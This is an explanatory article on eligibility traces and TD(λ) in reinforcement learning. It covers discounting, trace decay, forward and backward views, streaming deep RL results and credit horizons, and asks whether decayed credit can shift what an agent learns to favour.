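# Eligibility traces for delayed reward, and whether decayed credit can distort what an agent learns to pursue

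## Delayed reward and what an agent's objective means

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number that the designer attaches to events. The reward often comes late. A chess program may lose on move sixty because of a blunder on move thirty, and the learning algorithm has to divide the blame among all the program's moves. Many algorithms do this with an eligibility trace, a fading record of what the agent recently saw and did, which assigns most of the credit or blame to the latest steps and less to earlier ones. Often the fading affects only how quickly and smoothly the agent learns, but in some uses it also affects which outcomes the agent comes to favour.

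### A robot with one decision

A delivery robot starts in a storeroom, holding a parcel. It can push the parcel down a chute to a collection box, which earns a reward of 8.5 at once and ends the job. Or it can carry the parcel into a corridor, then through a lobby, then to the customer's door. The first two moves earn nothing and the third earns 10.

The storeroom, the corridor and the lobby are states. A state describes the agent's situation fully enough that what happens next depends only on the state and the action the agent takes. Pushing and carrying are actions, and one run from start to finish is an episode. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a mapping from each state to a probability for each action. A robot that always carries has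 a policy, and so does one that tosses a coin in the storeroom to choose between pushing and carrying.

The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onward, with each reward shrunk by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.95, carrying the parcel has a return of 0.95² × 10 = 9.025 from the storeroom, 9.5 from the corridor and 10 from the lobby, so carrying is better than using the chute. If the designer sets γ to 0.9 instead, the return for carrying from the storeroom is only 8.1 and the chute is better, although no reward has changed. So γ is part of the task's definition. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, a chapter comparing these algorithms with circuits in the brain, grants that the main advantage of weighting future rewards this way is mathematical simplicity.

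The trace decay λ, also between 0 and 1, is easy to confuse with the discount factor γ because both shrink quantities with delay. But λ is part of the learning method. Multiplied by γ, it sets how fast credit fades with distance from the reward. Changing γ changes the agent's objective, while changing λ appears to change only how the agent learns it.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy, and the value function gives this value for every state. If the robot always carries, the storeroom is worth 9.025. If it tosses a coin, the storeroom is worth the average of 9.025 and 8.5, about 8.76.

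### Learning values before the reward arrives

The robot starts without these values and has to learn an estimate of them, called the critic. The most direct way to train a critic is the Monte Carlo method, which waits until the episode ends, calculates the return that followed each state, and moves that state's estimate part of the way towards it.

The alternative relies on estimates improving along the way. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explains it with a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast chance of rain is 50 per cent on Monday and 75 per cent on Tuesday. A conventional learner waits until Saturday, then adjusts Monday's forecast up or down according to the weather. A temporal-difference (TD) learner raises its forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made.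 It does not need to store the whole week's observations until Saturday, and it spreads the computation over the week.

For an agent that collects rewards as it goes, the comparison between one step and the next is the TD error:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here r is the reward just received and V is the critic's estimate. A positive δ means the step turned out better than the critic estimated. The simplest TD method moves V(current state) by a fraction of δ and leaves every other estimate unchanged. Researchers call this method bootstrapping because it uses the critic's estimate of the next state in place of rewards not yet received.

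The two methods behave differently on the robot's errand. Suppose the robot always carries, every estimate starts at zero, γ is 0.95, and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. On the first trip, the one-step TD learner's error is zero until the robot reaches the door, where δ is 10, so only the lobby's estimate changes. The corridor's estimate first changes on the second trip, and the storeroom's on the third.

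| Episodes completed | One-step TD: storeroom | corridor | lobby | Full return: storeroom | corridor | lobby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 4.51 | 4.75 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.38 | 7.50 | 6.77 | 7.13 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 4.75 | 8.75 | 7.90 | 8.31 | 8.75 |
| 5 | 4.51 | 7.72 | 9.69 | 8.74 | 9.20 | 9.69 |
| 10 | 8.53 | 9.40 | 9.99 | 9.02 | 9.49 | 9.99 |

Waiting for the full return looks better here because nothing in the example is random. If the customer is out half the time, the return from the storeroom is sometimes 0 and sometimes 9.025, and the Monte Carlo estimate fluctuates with it. The TD learner moves the storeroom's estimate towards the corridor's, which already averages over many earlier trips. But the corridor's estimate may be wrong, especially early on, and that error then carries over to the storeroom's estimate. Daley, Machado and White (2024), in *Demystifying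 the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, describe the two methods as the ends of a scale, with high bias at the one-step end and high variance at the Monte Carlo end. λ sets the point between them.

Barto explains the critic's purpose by distinguishing a tactical objective, which covers only the immediate consequences of an action, from a strategic objective, which covers the long run. A good critic lets a tactical learner serve a strategic objective, because a move into a promising state immediately produces a positive error, long before any reward arrives. If the critic already assigns the corridor a value of 9.5, the robot's decision to carry can get the credit it deserves on the very next step.

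### Who gets the credit

The temporal credit assignment problem is to work out which earlier actions contributed to a later outcome. Marvin Minsky posed it in 1961, asking how to distribute credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. Pignatelli and colleagues find that later researchers keep paraphrasing Minsky's question and broadly agree on an informal idea of credit, but have not settled on a mathematical definition. They illustrate the problem with a small maze in which the agent picks one of two actions at every state, but only the first choice determines whether it reaches the reward.

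In *On Temporal Credit Assignment and Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam and Griffiths illustrate the problem with a harder variant from a suite of tests for reinforcement learning agents. The agent sees a weather forecast and decides whether to take an umbrella. It then makes a long series of decisions that have no effect. At the end it may rain, and the agent earns a positive reward if it has the umbrella and a negative one if it does not. All the credit belongs to the first decision, and the test's designers can put any number of idle steps between that decision and the reward. Arumugam and Griffiths think the problem matters more now than ever, because developers train language models by having them choose hundreds or thousands of tokens (word fragments) before a single pass-or-fail reward.

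### Where traces came from

The idea of eligibility began as a theory of brain cells. In *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, a report for the US Air Force Cambridge Research Laboratories, Klopf (1972) proposed that each neuron is a hedonist that works to obtain excitation and avoid inhibition. The consequences of firing reach a neuron only after a delay, so it needs a way to connect the two. Klopf proposed that when a neuron fires, the synapses (the junctions through which it receives its inputs) that were active in the build-up become eligible for change. Eligible excitatory synapses grow stronger if further excitation follows within a limited time, and eligible inhibitory synapses grow stronger if inhibition follows.

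In Klopf's rule, eligibility rises before it falls. Drawing on conditioning experiments, Klopf put the strongest effect at a delay of about 400 milliseconds, with no effect when the two signals coincide or are more than a few seconds apart. Klopf also warned that if an input could reinforce itself just by recurring, habits would form "without regard for their consequences". To prevent this, a synapse that helps to deliver a reinforcing signal does not change in response to that signal.

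Engineers soon simplified the curve so that eligibility jumps to its peak at once and then decays. *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) helped to establish this version. The paper's system had to balance a pole hinged to a movable cart by pushing on the cart's base, and the only training signal it received came when it failed, either because the pole fell too far or because the cart ran out of track. One of the system's two neuron-like elements learned which way to push. The other, an early critic, learned to turn the rare failures into a moment-to-moment evaluation. Barto recalls that the critic's learning rule came from Sutton's doctoral research, which was still under way at the time.

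That research became Sutton's 1984 thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. It contains the principle that Daley and colleagues call the recency heuristic, by which past actions receive credit "according to how recently they were made", with the credit falling steadily towards zero as the delay grows. Sutton's 1988 paper then treated prediction as a subject of its own and introduced the TD(λ) algorithm. When a prediction changes, TD(λ) also alters the predictions from k steps earlier, with a weight of λᵏ. Sutton allowed that other weightings might suit particular applications, but the exponential one lets a computer update the whole record from its previous value and the current step, without storing the history.

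So the familiar curve has its shape largely because it is easy to compute, and it contains no information about which actions cause which rewards in a given task. Daley and colleagues defend it as a reasonable choice when the agent knows nothing about its environment, because events close together in time are more likely to be causally connected. Arumugam and Griffiths liken it to the fallacy of *post hoc, ergo propter hoc* ("after it, therefore because of it"), which is a fair criticism at least for the umbrella problem.

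### Three senses of "objective"

Asking whether decayed credit can distort an agent's objective requires saying which objective is meant. The intended objective is what the designer wants the agent to achieve, such as delivering parcels to customers' doors. The specified objective is the expected discounted reward as the designer defined it, here with rewards of 10 at the door and 8.5 at the chute, and γ = 0.95. The learned objective is the ranking of outcomes shown by the trained agent's value estimates or choices. If the trained robot uses the chute whenever both routes are open, its learned objective ranks the chute first. This definition relies only on observable estimates and behaviour, and leaves open whether trained systems have goals in some richer sense.

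The specified objective can differ from the intended one. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 10 whenever the robot reaches the door, but forgets to check that it is carrying the parcel. A robot that leaves the parcel on the storeroom floor gets the same reward, and gets it sooner if the parcel was slowing it down. Better learning would not help, because a flawless learner would find this policy and keep using it, so the designer has to rewrite the reward.

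The learned objective can also depart from the specified one when the reward function is exactly right. Suppose the original rewards are restored, but the learning rule credits the storeroom decision with whatever reward follows, shrunk by γ and by a further factor of 0.9 for each step of delay, and nothing in the rule makes up for the extra shrinkage. The chute's reward is immediate, so it gets its full 8.5. Carrying gets 10 × (0.95 × 0.9)², or 7.31. The robot's estimates settle at those figures however many episodes it completes, so it picks the chute. The extra factor acts as a second discount that nobody specified, and the robot behaves as if the designer had set γ to 0.855.

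In a task small enough to solve by hand, we can separate the two faults by computing the best policy directly from the written rewards and the written γ, without any learning. If that policy already neglects the customer, the reward is wrong. If it carries the parcel to the door and the trained robot does not, the problem arose during learning. Credit assignment may be the cause, but the robot may also have had too few episodes or explored too little, or its critic may be too crude to distinguish one state from another.

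A wrong ranking during learning is not always a distortion. In the table, the full-return learner's estimate for carrying passes 8.5 on the fifth episode, and the one-step learner's passes it on the tenth. Until then, each learner undervalues the trip to the door. A robot that always took the action with the highest current estimate might try the chute, see 8.5, and never carry a parcel again, which would make a temporary error permanent. With enough exploration, both estimates rise to 9.025 and the ranking becomes correct.

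One-step TD uses the most severe decay, λ = 0, which passes no credit back beyond the step just taken. It still reaches the correct value because the critic's estimates carry the remaining credit back over later episodes. The rule that settled on 7.31 used a much milder factor of 0.9 and never reached the correct value. The severity of the decay therefore cannot explain the difference, so the question is which uses of decay change only how fast an agent learns and which change what it learns.

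## Writing the update: how a trace carries reward back

One-step TD took three trips to move any of the delivery reward back to the storeroom, because each error changes only the estimate for the state the robot has just left. In TD(λ), a single error can change many estimates. The algorithm keeps an eligibility trace for every state, a number that jumps when the agent visits the state and then fades. Each error changes every state's estimate in proportion to that state's trace.

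### The algorithm, line by line

Write z(s) for the trace of state s, and set every trace to 0 at the start of an episode. Each time the agent leaves a state, receives a reward r and arrives in the next state, TD(λ) makes four calculations, given here much as Daley and colleagues write them:

1. Multiply every trace by γλ: z(s) ← γλz(s).
2. Add 1 to the trace of the state the agent has just left.
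3. Compute the TD error: δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state).
4. Change every estimate in proportion to its trace: V(s) ← V(s) + αδz(s).

The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each update goes. In the robot example it was 0.5.

Line 1 contains γ because the objective discounts delayed rewards, and λ adds further fading. If λ is 0, line 1 erases every earlier trace and the algorithm reduces to one-step TD. If λ is 1, traces shrink by γ alone. According to the lecture slides *Eligibility Traces*, based on a textbook chapter of the same name, this is the discounting a Monte Carlo method needs. Even then, TD(λ) doesn't have to wait for the full return, so an agent that receives a terrible reward partway through an episode can change its behaviour before the episode ends.

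### Four states and one reward

Suppose states A, B, C and D always follow one another in that order, and leaving D ends the episode with a reward of 1. Every estimate starts at 0, and α = 0.5. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.8, each trace is multiplied by γλ = 0.72 at each step.

In the first episode, no estimate changes until the last step, because the first three steps bring no reward and all the estimates are 0. The traces still build up, and when the agent leaves D they are 1 for D, 0.72 for C, 0.72² = 0.518 for B and 0.72³ = 0.373 for A. The TD error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Multiplying it by the step size and each state's trace gives updates of 0.5 for D, 0.36 for C, 0.259 for B and 0.187 for A. With λ = 0, only D's estimate would change.

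The second episode starts with fresh traces but keeps the estimates, and now there are errors along the way:

| Step | TD error | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of episode | | 0.187 | 0.259 | 0.360 | 0.500 |
| A to B | 0.047 | 0.210 | 0.259 | 0.360 | 0.500 |
| B to C | 0.065 | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.360 | 0.500 |
| C to D | 0.090 | 0.257 | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.500 |
| D to end | 0.500 | 0.350 | 0.454 | 0.585 | 0.750 |

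The true values are 0.729 for A, 0.81 for B, 0.9 for C and 1 for D. After two episodes, A's estimate is still less than half its true value, but it nearly doubled in the second episode, and about two-fifths of that gain came from errors before the reward arrived.

Those errors explain why the extra fading does no lasting damage here. On the first episode, A gets credit of only 0.373 for a reward that is worth 0.729 from A, much as the faulty rule in the robot example undervalued the trip to the door. A keeps rising after that because a trace in TD(λ) multiplies a TD error, which includes the critic's own estimates, and the estimates for B, C and D are rising too. If TD(λ) instead moved A towards the faded reward every time, A would settle at 0.373. Once all four estimates are correct, every TD error along the chain is 0, so the fading no longer affects them.

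| Episodes completed | λ = 0.8: A | B | C | D | λ = 0: A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.187 | 0.259 | 0.360 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 0.454 | 0.585 | 0.750 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.729 | 0.844 | 0.969 | 0.137 | 0.405 | 0.731 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.721 | 0.805 | 0.897 | 0.999 | 0.604 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |

The estimates approach the same values with λ = 0.8 and λ = 0. D's estimate is identical in both settings throughout, since D is next to the reward and needs no trace. The difference grows with distance from the reward. After five episodes, A's estimate is 86 per cent of its true value with λ = 0.8 and 19 per cent with λ = 0.

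### The λ-return: the same update seen from the front

The four lines describe what the agent does with each error once it arrives. They leave unclear what target each estimate is moving towards, and for that we need the n-step return. Starting from a state S₀, the agent adds up n actual rewards and then bootstraps:

n-step return = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(Sₙ)

The one-step return is the target of one-step TD. If n reaches the end of the episode, the n-step return is the full Monte Carlo return. The λ-return averages all of them, with weights that fall by λ each time:

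λ-return = (1 − λ) × (1-step return + λ × 2-step return + λ² × 3-step return + …)

The factor 1 − λ makes the weights add up to 1. In an episode that ends, every return long enough to reach the end equals the full return, so the full return gets all the remaining weight.

At the start of the second episode, A's one-step return is 0.9 × 0.259 = 0.233, its two-step return is 0.81 × 0.36 = 0.292, its three-step return is 0.729 × 0.5 = 0.365, and its full return is 0.729. Weighted by 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512, these returns average 0.513. Moving A's value halfway from 0.187 to 0.513 gives 0.350, the same value the traces produced.

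The agreement follows from a short piece of algebra. The gap between the two-step return and the current estimate splits into two TD errors:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V(S₂) − V(S₀) = [r₀ + γV(S₁) − V(S₀)] + γ[r₁ + γV(S₂) − V(S₁)] = δ₀ + γδ₁

The terms in V(S₁) cancel. In the same way, the gap for the n-step return is δ₀ + γδ₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹δₙ₋₁. So the error δᵢ appears, multiplied by γⁱ, in every return longer than i steps, and the weights of all those returns add up to λⁱ. Averaging therefore gives:

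λ-return − V(S₀) = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

The trace of a state visited i steps ago is (γλ)ⁱ, so multiplying each new error by the trace and adding up the results produces the same sum, one term at a time. Researchers call the λ-return the forward view because it starts from a state and uses what comes later. They call the trace the backward view because the agent uses it to apply each new TD error to states it has already visited. The forward view is easier to reason about, but an agent can't compute it immediately because it depends on future rewards.

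### When the match is exact

The two views agreed exactly in the example because the chain never returns to a state. By the time an update changes the estimate for B, no later error in that episode depends on B. When states recur, later errors use estimates that have already changed, so the algebra above, which treats V as fixed, holds only approximately.

An agent can restore exact agreement by saving up its changes and applying them all when the episode ends. According to the slides, its estimates then do not improve during the episode, the computation piles up at the end, and the method cannot handle a task that never ends. So in practice agents update at every step and accept an approximation, which is usually a good one. The slides show that on a 19-state random walk, TD(λ) and the end-of-episode method perform almost identically at step sizes up to the best one for each λ. At larger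 step sizes, TD(λ) becomes much worse and may even be unstable.

*Effective Multi-step Temporal-Difference Learning for Non-Linear Function Approximation* (van Seijen, 2016) makes the comparison precise with a forward view that also works mid-episode. At every step, this "online λ-return algorithm" goes back to the estimates from the start of the episode and redoes all the updates, using λ-returns cut off at the current step. Van Seijen proves that the gap between its results and those of TD(λ), relative to how far TD(λ) has moved, shrinks to 0 as the step size does. But small step sizes slow learning, and because the algorithm redoes every update, each step of a long episode takes more computation than the last.

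True online TD(λ), which van Seijen and Sutton published in 2014, produces the same value estimates as the online λ-return algorithm, using a fixed amount of computation per step. It works for tables of values and for linear estimates, which are weighted sums of features of the state. It adds a correction for estimates that have changed since the previous step, and it changes how traces grow. In a table, it multiplies the faded trace of the current state by 1 − α before adding 1.

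### A state visited more than once

Line 2 of the algorithm produces an accumulating trace, because each visit adds to the existing value. A replacing trace instead resets to 1 at each visit. To see the difference, suppose the agent sometimes stays in D for a few steps before the episode ends. All estimates start at 0, and the settings are the same as in the earlier example.

| Visits to D in a row | Accumulating: trace | estimate | Replacing: trace | estimate | True online: trace | estimate |
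|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 2.24 | 1.12 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.49 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 3.44 | 1.72 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.56 | 0.78 |

No return from D can exceed 1, so the accumulating trace's estimate is already too high after three visits. This method adds up three corrections, each calculated as if the estimate were still 0. The true online method applies the corrections one at a time, so each closes only part of the gap left by the previous one. The replacing trace avoids overshooting because it counts only the latest visit.

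Van Seijen analyses a one-state task in the extreme case where γ and λ are both 1, so the trace does not decay. After T visits, TD(λ) with an accumulating trace moves the estimate by αT times its distance from the correct value, while the λ-return algorithm moves it by 1 − (1 − α)ᵀ times that distance, which never exceeds the full distance. With α = 0.5 and five visits, the factors are 2.5 and 0.97. In van Seijen's test, the best step size was about 0.15 for TD(λ) and 1 for the λ-return algorithm.

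Overshooting like this is a different error from settling on the wrong value. A smaller step size fixes the overshooting, but if the designer leaves the step size unchanged, the errors can compound until the estimates grow without limit.

### Traces that store gradients

A table needs an entry for every state, which is hopeless for a robot with a camera. A neural network instead calculates V from the agent's observations using a set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and every state shares them. The trace then has one entry per weight and stores gradients. The gradient of V at a state lists, for each weight, how fast the estimate would change if that weight increased slightly. With w for the weights and ∇V for the gradient, the updates become:

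z ← γλz + ∇V(current state)

w ← w + αδz

The table is a special case in which each state has its own weight. The gradient is then 1 for the current state's entry and 0 for all the others, so the update reduces to the original four lines.

When states share weights, the same trace becomes more powerful and harder to control. Suppose a network has two weights, both starting at 0, with V(C) = w₁ + 0.5w₂ and V(D) = 0.5w₁ + w₂. If the episode starts in C, the trace is (1, 0.5) after leaving C and 0.72 × (1, 0.5) + (0.5, 1) = (1.22, 1.36) after leaving D. The final error of 1 moves the weights to 0.61 and 0.68. That puts V(C) at 0.95 and V(D) at 0.985, compared with 0.36 and 0.5 in the table. Each state's update also raised the other's estimate, and after one episode V(C) exceeds its true value of 0.9.

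Van Seijen notes that features in a large network tend to stay active across much of the state space, so one long episode can behave like many visits to the same state. The usual remedies do not work here, because replacing traces require binary features and the derivation of true online TD(λ) requires gradients that do not depend on the weights. A network's gradients do depend on its weights, so the trace mixes gradients from several slightly different versions of the network. Van Seijen's solution, forward TD(λ), implements the λ-return update directly with about as much computation as one-step TD, but it delays each update.

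### Learning from each step and discarding it

Most deep reinforcement learning avoids these difficulties by storing experience. The agent saves past steps in a buffer and learns from batches of them, which averages out the noise of individual steps and lets it use each one several times. A streaming agent makes one update per step and then discards the step. When a reward arrives, the states that led to it are gone, so the agent cannot calculate their λ-returns. It can still update them through a trace, which uses the same amount of memory however long the episode lasts.

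Traces alone do not make streaming work. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) tested streaming agents on 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks. They scored each agent on a scale from 0 (random play) to 1 (the best result of any method compared). Even with traces and step sizes tuned for each task, a classic actor-critic, in which a critic's errors train a separate policy network (the actor), had a median score of 0.003 and diverged on 35 of the 50 control tasks. Standard batch algorithms limited to storing a single step did little better.

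Elsayed and colleagues' remedy, Stream-X, keeps the gradient trace, with λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.99, and tries to prevent any single step from ruining the network. It rescales observations and rewards to a standard size, normalises the signals inside each layer and starts with most of the weights at 0. To limit each update, the optimizer (the rule that turns δz into a change of weights) keeps a slowly fading record of the largest recent δz for each weight and divides δz by it, so that no weight can move by more than the step size at once.

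| Tasks | Stream-X agent | Streaming agents without the recipe | Agents with large buffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 Atari games | 0.975 | below 0.001 to 0.148 | 0.662 |
| 50 control tasks | 0.519 | 0.003 to 0.072 | 1.0 |

The Atari result comes from Stream-SARSA, which learns a value for each action, and the control result comes from Stream-RAC, an actor-critic with a trace on its critic only. Both used one fixed configuration for all their tasks, while the other streaming agents used the best of 30 configurations for each task. The 1.0 slightly favors the buffered agents, since it uses the better of two algorithms on every control task.

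Elsayed and colleagues also removed the agent's components one at a time. On the Atari game Frostbite, turning traces off by setting λ to 0 severely damaged performance, as did removing any of several other components. On Enduro, the agent's final performance was about the same with or without traces. With these settings, a trace falls below a tenth of its starting value in ten steps, so even an agent that benefits from traces must rely on its critic to credit actions for rewards that arrive later.

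Agents that learn by Q-learning, which estimates the value of always taking the best-looking action, shorten their traces further. Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues explain in *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) that these agents reset the trace to 0 whenever they take an exploratory action, because what follows no longer reflects the best-looking choice. Early in training, when most actions are exploratory, a trace therefore seldom reaches back more than a step or two. Nilaksh and colleagues address a different weakness of streaming, which is that the network learns from each step only once. They train it to predict future rewards and also its own internal representation of the next five observations. They add this second update separately so that it never enters the trace. It sped up learning on every game they tested with QRC(λ), an algorithm from *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient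 Eligibility Traces* (2025) that builds its training objective from λ-returns. Their version relaxes the streaming rules slightly by keeping a small, fixed-size store of recent frames.

In *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) first decide how much the network's predictions should change, then calculate the step size that would achieve it. With a trace, one update changes the predictions for many past states, so they control a weighted average of those changes, with weights that fade by γλ. They show that the obvious shortcut, dividing by the squared size of the trace, makes updates too small when successive gradients point the same way. It multiplies the update by 1 − λ, which cuts it to a fifth at λ = 0.8, so the longest and most consistent traces have the least effect. Their agent averaged a return of 6,227 on a simulated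 humanoid, against 4,920 for an earlier Stream-X agent. Without reward scaling, their agent still reached 5,534, while the Stream-X agent fell to 1,011. One update of SAC, a standard algorithm with a large buffer, takes more than 100 times as much computation as one update of their agent.

Sharifnassab and colleagues also note that this method could change what an agent learns, because its step size depends on the current sample. For a critic, this mostly changes how quickly it learns about different states, but a policy's sample includes the action, so the rule can give some actions more weight than others and push the policy in a different direction on average. They saw no harm in their experiments, but they list this as an open problem. The bias comes from the step size and would occur with any λ.

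A trace also cannot assign credit to something the gradient leaves out. Farr, Reddi and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning*, show this with a memory test. The agent sees a cue, then a run of uninformative observations, and earns its reward by reproducing the cue at the end, so its network has to learn to hold the cue in its internal state. A streaming agent normally calculates its gradient over a single step, which omits how the weights affected that internal state earlier. Farr and colleagues gave four agents the same trace-based algorithm. The three with no memory or one-step gradients collapsed on chains longer than 16 steps. The fourth kept a running calculation of how its weights had affected its internal state, and it stayed near the maximum score up to 48 steps. On eight simulated walking and running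 tasks with part of the observation hidden, this method matched a batch algorithm on one, beat it on one, failed to learn one and trailed on five.

Streaming agents do best when the world changes, since they have no store of outdated experience. Elsayed and colleagues switched the floor under a simulated four-legged robot between high grip and almost none every 2 million steps. Their streaming actor-critic recovered after each change and generally did better each time a surface returned, while SAC's performance collapsed at the first switch and never recovered. The researchers do not claim to know how much of the advantage comes from having no buffer and how much from the rest of their method. Streaming agents also have the advantage of needing little memory. Another of the team's agents learned Pong on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory, and went from winning about 45 per cent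 of its games to about 97 per cent. Everything it carried from step to step, including the trace, fitted in about 70 kilobytes.

In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) disabled one leg of a walking robot that had already learned its task in simulation. Its success rate dropped to 6 per cent. Streaming updates with traces and limited steps raised it to a peak of 94 to 97 per cent, depending on the optimizer, compared with 41 per cent for batch training. A streaming agent with Adam, the most common optimizer in deep learning, reached only 19 per cent. This agent had neither traces nor limited steps, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, though Vitchutripop and colleagues take it as evidence that both are critical. Results were weaker when robots had to handle objects. After the experimenters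 moved the target in a cube-pushing task, the best agent's success rate rose to 78 per cent, then fell to around 20 per cent as it continued learning.

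## Setting the decay: how far back credit reaches

In the four-state chain, where γλ was 0.72, A still got more than a third as much credit as D. If A had been 100 steps before D, it would have got about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ times as much. Tasks with long delays need a slower decay, and when γλ is close to 1, a small change in it greatly changes how far back credit reaches.

### Horizon and half-life

An error reaches a state k steps back with a weight of (γλ)ᵏ. Adding up these weights for every k gives a geometric series:

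1 + γλ + (γλ)² + … = 1/(1 − γλ)

This total is the credit horizon. With γλ = 0.95 it is 20, as much credit as if the latest 20 steps each got a full share and earlier steps got nothing. The real cut-off is gradual, and about 36 per cent of the weight lies further back than that. The half-life h is the number of steps over which a trace halves. Solving (γλ)ʰ = 0.5 gives:

h = ln 0.5 / ln(γλ)

| γλ | Half-life (steps) | Total weight | Share left after 100 steps | Share left after 1,000 steps |
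|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 5 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻⁹⁷ |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 0.37 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the credit that reaches back 1,000 steps by about 8,500.

### The same trace from different settings

The trace depends only on the product γλ, but γ is also part of the objective, so two agents with identical traces can learn different values.

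Suppose a reward of 10 arrives 20 steps after some state. One agent has γ = 0.95 and λ = 1, and another has γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. Both start with every estimate at 0 and use a step size of 0.5. Their traces are identical, and after one episode both estimate the state's value at 1.79. With more episodes, the first agent's estimate settles at 3.58, which is the value of a reward of 10 at a distance of 20 steps under its objective. The second agent's estimate keeps rising towards 10.

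The faster of the two decays, γ or λ, largely determines the credit horizon. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives λ = 0.95 as a common starting point. With γ = 0.99, the credit horizon is then 17 steps. If the designer raises γ to 0.999, the objective's horizon becomes about ten times longer, but the credit horizon only grows to 20 steps.

In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain that when the goal is the total undiscounted reward, setting γ below 1 biases training even if the critic is accurate, while setting λ below 1 biases it only if the critic is inaccurate. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk and got the best results with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. Those ranges give credit horizons of 20 to 67 steps, or 0.2 to 0.67 seconds of walking, in episodes that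 could last 20 seconds.

### How credit gets past the horizon

A short horizon can work because credit also travels through the critic. Suppose a chain has 101 states, with a single reward for leaving the last one, and the step size is 0.5. The table shows how quickly the agent learns the value of the first state, 100 steps earlier. The results are the same for any γ above 0, since γ scales the estimate and the true value by the same factor.

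| λ | Share of true value learned in the first episode | Episodes needed to learn half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 201 |
| 0.8 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 41 |
| 0.95 | 0.3% | 11 |
| 0.99 | 18% | 3 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |

With λ = 0, credit moves back at most one state per episode, and the step size halves that pace. With λ = 0.95, the first state's value is updated from estimates typically about 20 steps ahead, which have themselves been updated from states nearer the reward. Credit travels from the reward to the first state in about five stages, although a single trace would carry almost none of it that far.

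This route also passes on the critic's errors, which later episodes usually correct. If the critic's states share weights, later episodes may not correct those errors fully, and then λ can also affect the final values the agent learns.

### Bias against variance

A longer trace relies less on the critic but adds more noise. *Is temporal discounting all you need?* (2022), a blog post on credit assignment, gives the example of a student who wants a rewarding week and has a quiz on Friday. If the credit for studying includes every reward that follows, it also includes how much the student enjoyed dinner on Thursday. Over many weeks the effect of the dinners averages out, but in any one week it can hide the benefit of studying.

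Kearns and Singh (2000), in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, put limits on both effects. They divide learning into phases. In each phase the learner gets n new runs from every state and replaces each estimate with the average of its targets from those runs. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and "error" means the largest error in any state's estimate. For the k-step return, they prove that with probability at least 1 − p:

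new error ≤ ε × (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) + γᵏ × old error

Here ε = √(3 log(k/p)/n) bounds how far the average of each of the first k rewards is likely to differ from its true mean. The first term is the variance, which grows as the return includes more rewards. The second is the bias from the old estimates, which shrinks as bootstrapping moves further into the future.

Averaging the factors γᵏ with the weights of the λ-return gives the share of the old error that survives a phase:

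γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ)

*Stabilizing Temporal Difference Learning via Implicit Stochastic Recursion* (2025) uses the same factor in its error bound for a modified TD(λ). The noise term is harder because the λ-return includes every reward in the run. Kearns and Singh limit the sampling error in the first k rewards, assume the worst about the rest, and pick the k that gives the tightest limit:

noise = the smallest value, over k, of ε × (1 − (γλ)ᵏ)/(1 − γλ) + (γλ)ᵏ/(1 − γλ)

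When n is large, this is roughly ε times the credit horizon. The next table applies the formula with the settings the paper uses for its own curves: 3,000 runs per state in each phase, γ = 0.9, p = 0.1 and a starting error of 1.

| λ | Share of old error kept per phase | Error limit after 1 phase | 5 phases | 10 phases | 100 phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
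| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
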